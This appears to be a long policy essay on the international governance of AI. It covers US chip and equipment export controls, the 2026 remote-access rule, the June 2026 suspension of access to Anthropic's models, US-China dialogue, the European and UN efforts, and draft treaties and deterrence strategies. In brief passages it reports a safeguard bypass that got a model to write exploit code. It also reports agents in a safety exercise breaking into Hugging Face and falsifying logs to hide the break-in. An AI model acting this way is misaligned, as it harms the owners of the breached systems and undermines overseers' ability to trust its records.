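Controls on chips work only while China cannot make equally good chips itself, so the United States has also tried to deny China the machines for making them. The United States could not do this alone because, although American companies make many of these machines, the Dutch company ASML and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon make others that a Chinese factory would need.

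American officials began pressing the Dutch government in about 2018 to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. None of these machines has legally reached China. After October 2022 the Americans also wanted limits on the next-best machines. The Dutch trade minister said her country would not simply copy the American rules. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding, but they never published its text. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own export licensing rules that year. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its list of controlled equipment in October 2023, it was partly catching up with Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

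The allies negotiated, but the United States could threaten to act without them. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from a factory in San Diego, which gives Washington a legal basis for controlling them. In 2024 American officials warned the Dutch and Japanese governments that they might use this power. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then extended American controls to many more foreign-made machines, but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with comparable controls. These countries kept the right to license their own exports by making roughly the decisions Washington wanted. CoCom's members had been in a similar position, except that they could formally veto additions to its control list.

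China stocked up on chipmaking machines before the restrictions took effect, and ASML made more than a third of its 2024 machine sales there. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used ASML's older machines to make chips the controls were meant to prevent, though slowly and with more waste. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen, some of them formerly at ASML, had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project expected that to take until about 2030.

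China also has a chokepoint, because it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences to trade in goods containing even traces of them, a rule much like the American one on foreign-made chips. Weeks later China suspended the measure in a trade truce, and the United States suspended a new export rule in return. Each country can now answer the other's controls with damaging restrictions, which makes those controls harder to maintain.

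### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain in which the culprit might be a "customers' customers' customer" (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). Nvidia and the Justice Department are both investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, though Huang said Nvidia had found no proof against it.

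Estimates of chip smuggling are rough. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that $1 billion of banned chips entered China in a few months of 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chips to have a way to confirm their location.

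Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them, and mostly legal. A Chinese company could train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing anything. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented foreign chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

BIS restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A data centre outside the United States that contains American-controlled chips now needs a licence to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or about twenty other countries. BIS scores a chip by multiplying the operations it can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores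 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The limit is a total score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The chips stuck in Hong Kong could supply almost 800 times that limit.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers chips already installed abroad. A data centre in Thailand that bought its chips legally two years ago may therefore need American permission to take on a new customer. Exporters must find out who owns the data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

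The same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. This may benefit the enforcing country's own companies, as with the aviation audits. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, and that BIS could put companies on its trade blacklist.

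The controls still have gaps. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, though that would be a poor way to train a large model because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The rule also has a weak legal basis. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had even backed a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed.

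### How much the controls have slowed China

The best evidence of an effect is a forecast from one unnamed person familiar with the operations of Moonshot, a Beijing company that rents most of its training compute abroad. The person told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Business Times' version of the report, adds that Moonshot's next flagship model might slip to the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia and is looking for compute in Europe.

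Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is already late with its next model. One of Reuters' sources attributed this partly to safeguards against *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one, and said the new chip rule could delay the model further. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, have become better at detecting and blocking distillation. Private companies control this restriction, and it has gaps, as the nuclear suppliers' cartel did when some members preferred to sell. Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta, according to the same report, though it has denied that distillation explains its best results.

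The leading Chinese models are mostly *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 on a broad index of AI ability, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap between another pair of Chinese and American models at six to seven months. In September, Mozilla had estimated that open-weight models lagged by three to six months.

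A lag of several months after four years of controls is a modest result if the aim was to keep China from building advanced AI. But the lag is weak evidence of where China would be without the controls, because American companies have also spent far more and Chinese developers had smuggled and rented chips for most of that time. In 2025 the chip shortage seemed to affect running models more than training them. Moonshot's customers complained that its new model was painfully slow, and the company admitted it.

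The next year or two should be a better test, since the new rule affects training directly. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he expects the gap to widen in the near term. He also thinks the rule could eventually leave China less vulnerable, because developers will adapt to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If that happens, the United States will have less influence over China's AI development.

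### From rationing the world to Pax Silica

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control compute almost everywhere. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy nothing, and dozens of countries in between had national quotas. This middle group included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, none of which had agreed to the rule. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to the Allies' rationing in the First World War.

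That May, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, partly because the rule had offended so many friendly governments. The November 2026 rule formally abolished the earlier one.

In December 2025 the State Department launched a looser coalition called Pax Silica. Its founding partners included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. Members sign a short, non-binding declaration on securing the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI. They also say they will protect sensitive technology and rely less on suppliers that might use their position to coerce others. This plainly refers to China. In return, members can expect investment and easier access to American technology.

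The State Department wrote the programme and invited the members, but nobody threatened them into joining, and they can leave without a formal penalty. Membership also guarantees very little. Singapore had belonged for almost a year when BIS named it as a likely route for diverted chips.

### The suspension of June 2026

The United States can also deny foreigners access to the models themselves. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either version, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend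 access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the incident, but it named the models, so others could check. If the claim is correct, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a model outside American control.

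On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It dropped the controls on 30 June, and both versions were back the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had built a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models for testing, quick warning of serious safeguard failures, and computing power for research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result an uneasy truce and cites a report that Anthropic had earlier refused a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

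The company and the government therefore bargained under pressure over how to restore access to the models. The foreign users who had lost access had no part in the bargaining.

The legal authority for the order was doubtful. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), lawyers from the firm Mayer Brown write that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had advised for years that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The order set a precedent for Washington imposing such controls, but the government soon withdrew it, leaving unsettled whether the law allows them.

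### How the European Union binds foreign companies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers an AI system or model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign systems if people use their output in the EU. If a bank in Frankfurt hires a company in India to screen its job applicants with AI, the Act applies to the Indian company.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model could cause large-scale harm. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can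 also order a model off the market.

The EU's 27 governments and its parliament negotiated its AI rules with each other, and foreign governments had no vote. Companies had more influence because they could comment on drafts of a code of practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, but it then gives up the revenue. Companies often follow European rules everywhere because making a separate version for Europe would cost more than complying, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect".

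The EU's AI Act leaves out some of the most dangerous possibilities, including military and national security uses, and it has little power over a model that a company uses only inside its own labs in California. Its effect also depends on how willing the EU is to antagonize the United States. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limits on chip exports on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Three months later the Commission proposed delaying many of the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by more than a year. European companies had also asked for a delay, so American pressure was at most part of the reason.

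### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Some people want to go beyond separate controls and base AI governance on a coalition's lasting advantage. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply of chips, deny chips to adversaries and develop powerful AI first. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Eventually even its strongest adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to keep competing. In the terms of bargaining theory, the coalition would worsen other states' outside option, which is what they get if they refuse, while improving what they get by joining.

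Within weeks, Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, published the best-known objection, *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so a coalition that raced to build it might win and then lose control of it. The lead would then be no use, and the race would have left less time to solve the control problem.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that AI development can't be stopped, because others would continue if the democracies paused. But he thinks that denying chips and chipmaking machines to autocracies could slow them by a few years, giving democracies time to build AI more carefully. In his view, laws and common standards would restrain the race among the democracies' own companies. That month he also compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North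 Korea.

The reply depends on the size of the American lead over China. A lead of six or seven months is much shorter than one of a few years, and American companies would probably use some of it to compete with each other. Amodei can fairly answer that the United States has never applied the strict controls he wants. His company would also profit from weaker Chinese rivals, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but does not refute it.

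Another weakness of the offer to other countries is that weaker states will hesitate to depend on a leader that can change its mind, as Ikenberry argued about the order after 1945. In June 2026 the United States cut off Anthropic's foreign customers, including those in allied countries, without notice. Governments will probably consider that when they choose between American AI and a Chinese model that they can download and keep.

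### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use it to gain dominance. The state could begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Since every leading state could do this, each would hesitate to try for dominance. The three writers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists to some degree.

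Several researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, replied that the analogy between sabotaging AI projects and nuclear deterrence fails. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, and everyone can see a nuclear attack. Sabotage has to succeed before the project does, and outsiders can only guess at the project's progress. This makes sabotage a form of preventive attack, which risks starting a war by mistake.

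A state that would lose little by sabotaging a rival's AI project needs less evidence to do it, so it may well sabotage a project that was no threat. If it expects the rival to retaliate, it may lose more than it gains from delaying the project, and its threat of sabotage becomes hard to believe. A threat is easiest to believe when the state would lose little by carrying it out, but such sabotage may not achieve much. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them.

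Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered critics later in 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that rivals can watch above all for the use of AI to improve AI with little human involvement, and point out that states have deterred each other before without agreeing on exact limits. This seems right about deterrence in general, but a state would still have to judge from outside how far a company had automated its research.

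The other two authors have since put their efforts elsewhere. Wang moved to Meta in June 2025 to lead a new lab whose stated aim was superintelligence. Two months later, Schmidt and Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with superhuman AI and should do more to spread existing AI, as China was doing.

The 2025 strategy also includes steps to make sabotage less likely to lead to war. States would tell each other which actions would provoke a response, build large data centres away from cities, and perhaps allow inspections that reveal whether a project is dangerous without exposing its secrets. Rivals would have to agree on what inspectors may see, because they could not impose inspections on each other by threatening sabotage alone. Coe and Vaynman found that this problem was central to failures of arms control.

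## What countries have agreed about AI

The United States and China have agreed to keep talking about the risks of AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the American treasury secretary, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They have not agreed to inspect each other's AI projects. Larger groups of countries have written a treaty on AI and human rights and set up United Nations bodies to study and discuss AI. Very little of this limits what a developer may build, but researchers at an American institute have drafted a much stricter treaty that would.

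### The American-Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but the Biden administration held no second round before leaving office. Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing two years later. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue the following week.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first session in the United States in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that it was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. Including AI in those consultations brings in senior officials, but a dispute over tariffs could also disrupt the AI talks.

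Xi visited Washington later that month. According to the White House's summary, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry announced both measures too.

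The United States and China did not quite agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

Neither commitment requires a government to change what its developers do. The announcements include no way to check whether a country has reported an incident, and no penalty for failing to report one.

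### What the incident channel would need

The channel could still matter a great deal in a crisis. Suppose a company in one country is testing an AI agent, a model that acts on its own, and the agent breaks into computers in the other country and shuts down a hospital. That country's government might mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick warning, with technical details that its experts could check, might prevent that.

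Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. VOA reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to the job. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November there was no public answer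 on who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert.

This is partly a coordination problem, since neither country gains from a war that starts with an accident. But the country where the accident began has reasons to keep quiet, because in giving a warning it would have to admit fault and might reveal what its most advanced models can do. The country receiving the warning worries that the other might launch a real attack and then report it as an accident. The channel will probably work best for incidents that the victim would notice anyway, because the other country then gains little by staying silent.

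Bessent described wider ambitions in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier mentioned agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons reaching terrorists or other private groups. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary listed none of the work on testing or human authority. Bessent also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the countries.

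The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed the next round for 27 November. Expectations were low. Chris McGuire, a former official on the American National Security Council, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the countries would allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought a realistic goal was just for each side to begin explaining how it saw the risks.

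Some outsiders wanted the governments to go further. In an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Agreeing on a minimum set of tests would be a much bigger commitment than comparing methods, because each of the two countries would have to impose the tests on its own companies.

### The Shenzhen understanding

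Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI. He said first that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

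The difference is large. Suppose a general orders an attack by 500 drones, which then find and choose their own targets. The attack satisfies the second version because a human launched it, but it breaks the first because the drones make hundreds of military decisions with no human involved.

VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so there is no text to show which version the leaders meant. In his remarks as published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping AI under human control. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower but firmer agreement, affirming that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of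 their meeting.

Even with a precise text, compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images, but they can't tell from those images whether an officer thought about a computer's recommendation before approving it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions humans must make. A country could then officially require human approval for every decision while machines in effect made them.

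Both armed forces also have reasons to reduce the human role. Liao says that China's military wants AI so it can decide and act faster than its enemies. Frudd (2026) recounts in *Bessent* that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. A side whose weapons must wait for a person may lose to one whose weapons can act in seconds. Keeping a person involved therefore requires restraint, and there is currently no verification that either side does so and no penalty if it doesn't.

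An agreement to keep humans in control may still hold for the gravest decisions. A leader who lets software start a major war loses control over the most important choice a government can make, so both governments probably want a human to make that choice whatever the other does. That reasoning is much weaker for decisions about a single drone over a battlefield.

### The European convention and the United Nations

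Most international work on AI takes place among larger groups of countries, and little of it is binding. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states, the rich countries of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

The clearest exception to the lack of binding rules is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. It was negotiated at the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. The European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it, but signatories do not have to carry it out until they ratify it, and the United States has not done so.

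The convention requires members to ensure that their public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, if an agency uses AI to decide who receives a benefit, the people affected should be able to learn enough about the decision to challenge it. American negotiators had pressed to leave private companies out. The final text lets each member choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to companies or deal with them in some other way. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and it lets members exempt activities that protect national security.

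Members must report on what they have done under the convention, first within two years of joining and then regularly. If two members disagree about whether one has broken the rules, they are supposed to negotiate. A member can leave with about three months' notice, and the others do not have to restrict trade with it. The convention would have little effect on a company training a dangerous model for its own use or for an army.

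The United Nations has concentrated on sharing information about AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI each year, and a yearly Global Dialogue where governments and others discuss it. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel's reports do not tell governments what to do and are not binding. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026.

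China prefers the United Nations as the main forum. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who was asked whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI globally and said China wanted the UN to be "the main channel". In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI might end up limited to a few countries and companies. The proposal is more about sharing AI with poorer countries and aligning national rules than about limiting what anyone builds. It also responds to American chip controls, because China would be offering access to countries whose access the United States had tried to ration.

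### Rules for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2013, mostly under a UN convention on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Supporters of the landmine ban left the same forum for this reason in the 1990s.

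In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to work out the elements of an agreement, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. In November 2026 they decided to start drafting rules. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could again pursue it in another forum. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for more consultations on these weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But a treaty without the main military powers would bind few of the countries most likely to build the most advanced weapons. Chesterman adds that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia.

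| | Who is bound | To what | How others check | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue and incident channel** | United States and China | Hold talks and set up a warning channel | No agreed method | No agreed penalty |
| **Shenzhen understanding** | United States and China, by the American account | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | No agreed method | No agreed penalty |
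| **European convention** | Countries that ratify it | Protect human rights when using AI | Members' own reports | Negotiation |
| **UN panel and Dialogue** | Nobody | Study and discussion | Nothing to check | Nothing to breach |
| **Autonomous weapons talks** | Nobody yet | Draft rules | Undecided | Undecided |

### What Washington and Beijing refuse

The American government has said it does not want these talks to lead to anything stronger. Days after the September summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Stan (2026) adds in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States had asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation"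 that would stifle the technology, according to VOA.

Trump has not rejected all rules, however. Frudd reports that after the same summit he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if the regulations destroyed trillions of dollars of value. The United States seems to object mainly to international bodies that could tell it what to do, whereas a deal between two leaders leaves each free to stop cooperating.

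China speaks more favorably of global governance but has not offered to slow down either. A government plan from August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent uptake of AI agents and new AI devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected when the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

Each country has a reason to refuse a freeze. A freeze would end the United States' chance to extend its lead. It would also leave China in second place when, as McGuire observes, China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump told reporters after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins". If both leaders think this, they are in the kind of race that Stein thought arms control could hardly end, in which each side cares mainly about being ahead. A freeze becomes possible only if both leaders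 come to fear something about the race more than they fear losing it.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting people go on using existing AI but stopping developers from making it more capable, possibly for decades. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with current methods. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of this would justify a halt.

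It limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Fewer than 10²²** | No approval needed |
| **Between 10²² and 10²⁴** | Approval and monitoring |
| **More than 10²⁴** | Banned |

The ban begins at a tenth of the amount of training computation at which the European Union presumes that a model could cause large-scale harm. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

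Inspectors can enforce it only if they know where the chips are. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 running at half its top speed does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so 16 of them do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would pass the lower threshold in about a week and reach the upper one in two years. A hidden group of 1,000 H100s could reach the upper threshold in twelve days.

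Scher and colleagues think tracking new chips is not enough, because a few thousand missing old ones could still train a banned model, even if new chips soon outnumbered old ones a hundred to one. Intelligence agencies and police would therefore search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informers and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to confirm that their owners were only running existing models. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

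The most controversial part is a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to verify. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed to reach a given ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that takes 16 chips two years today would take them 81 days after two years of research, and nine days after four. If research continued, ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to need monitoring, and no inspectorate could watch them all.

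Verifying a research ban is harder than counting chips, but Scher and colleagues think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest someone had done forbidden research. Specialised systems, such as those that drive cars, would stay legal.

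An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run all this. Each could also check on the other by its own means, because neither would fully trust shared inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that inspection could leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead. They also admit that the powers to monitor chips and researchers could serve an authoritarian government, but they think a company or state that controlled a superintelligence would be a greater danger.

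They see no political will for the full agreement yet, so they propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods would fit that first stage. Moving to later stages looks much harder. Baruch's plan for atomic energy called for an early survey of the world's uranium, which would have exposed the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs. A search for hidden chips would likewise show each country where the other's computing power was before either could be sure that the other would accept the limits. The exposure would be more equal this time, since both countries have large data centres, which are hard to hide.

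### How the draft treats countries that refuse

The United States and China cannot make this agreement work by themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the closest developer elsewhere would probably match today's most advanced models in a couple of years. The halt therefore has to cover every country able to train a large model, including those that disagree with it.

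They expect most governments to join willingly once they understand the danger, and would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would lose access to AI chips and the machines for making them, and could face economic sanctions and visa bans. If members found a country still working towards superintelligence, they could turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage or an air raid. They could use the same measures against a member that openly broke the agreement.

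The document is an agreement for the United States, China and countries that share their fear, but it is imposed on any government that thinks the danger is exaggerated and wants to build its own advanced AI. That government would have a seat on the council only if the founders offered one, and if it refused to join, it would go without chips and might be attacked. The nuclear powers also settled the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty among themselves, but that treaty survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs. By the document's reasoning, the superintelligence agreement could not survive if even one country stayed out and built superintelligence.

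How far the members would go depends on how dangerous they think an outsider's project is and how sure they are that it exists. Suppose a government thinks the project has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which it counts as a loss of 10,000. Its expected loss is 1,000, so an attack that involves a loss of 200 is worthwhile if it has better than a 20 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the government is only 30 percent sure that the project exists, an attack still makes sense if it is more than two-thirds likely to work. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand expects to lose only 10, and would not attack even if it were certain that the project existed.

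Members who accept the institute's view of the risk would therefore have reason to use force on weak evidence, while those who doubt it would have little reason to enforce the agreement and might sell chips to the outsider.

Coercion also works worst against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Together they could deny chips to almost anyone else, but if one of them left the agreement, the other would have to punish a nuclear-armed rival with its own chip industry. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The researchers chose to leave existing chips in place, which keeps today's AI in use but would let either country quickly resume large training runs if it quit. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them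 might delay such a country by a decade or more, but neither government has shown any sign of accepting that loss.

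## Arguments about whether AI rules will be agreed or imposed

The founders of the draft treaty against superintelligence would agree to its rules and impose them on everyone else, which would make them a cartel. Other writers forecast dominance, in which one country gets so far ahead that it needs no treaty; settlement, in which rivals reach an agreement before either wins; or drift, in which no effective rules arrive in time.

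### Dominance: one country outgrows the rest

The *Thucydides trap* is the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake a leading one. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative essay, suggests that AI could end such rivalries for good. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, might make growth so rapid that one country outgrows the others.

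Tom Davidson works through the economics in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A country with AGI and robots could spend its output on more artificial workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is how strongly size feeds growth. Suppose k is 0.001, a leading bloc starts with an output of 60, and the rest of the world, trading as a single economy, starts with 40.

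| | Start | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 16.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading bloc** | 60 | 150 | 600 | 6,000 |
| **Rest of the world** | 40 | 67 | 100 | 118 |
| **Leading bloc's share** | 60% | 69% | 86% | 98% |

If both had grown at the same constant rate, the shares would have stayed at 60 and 40 percent. The equation gives infinite output soon after the last column, so it can only describe growth before physical limits begin to matter.

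The leader needs more than half of world output at the start, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks its lead in AI could plausibly raise that to about 70 percent, which would require American output to grow roughly eightfold relative to everyone else's. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

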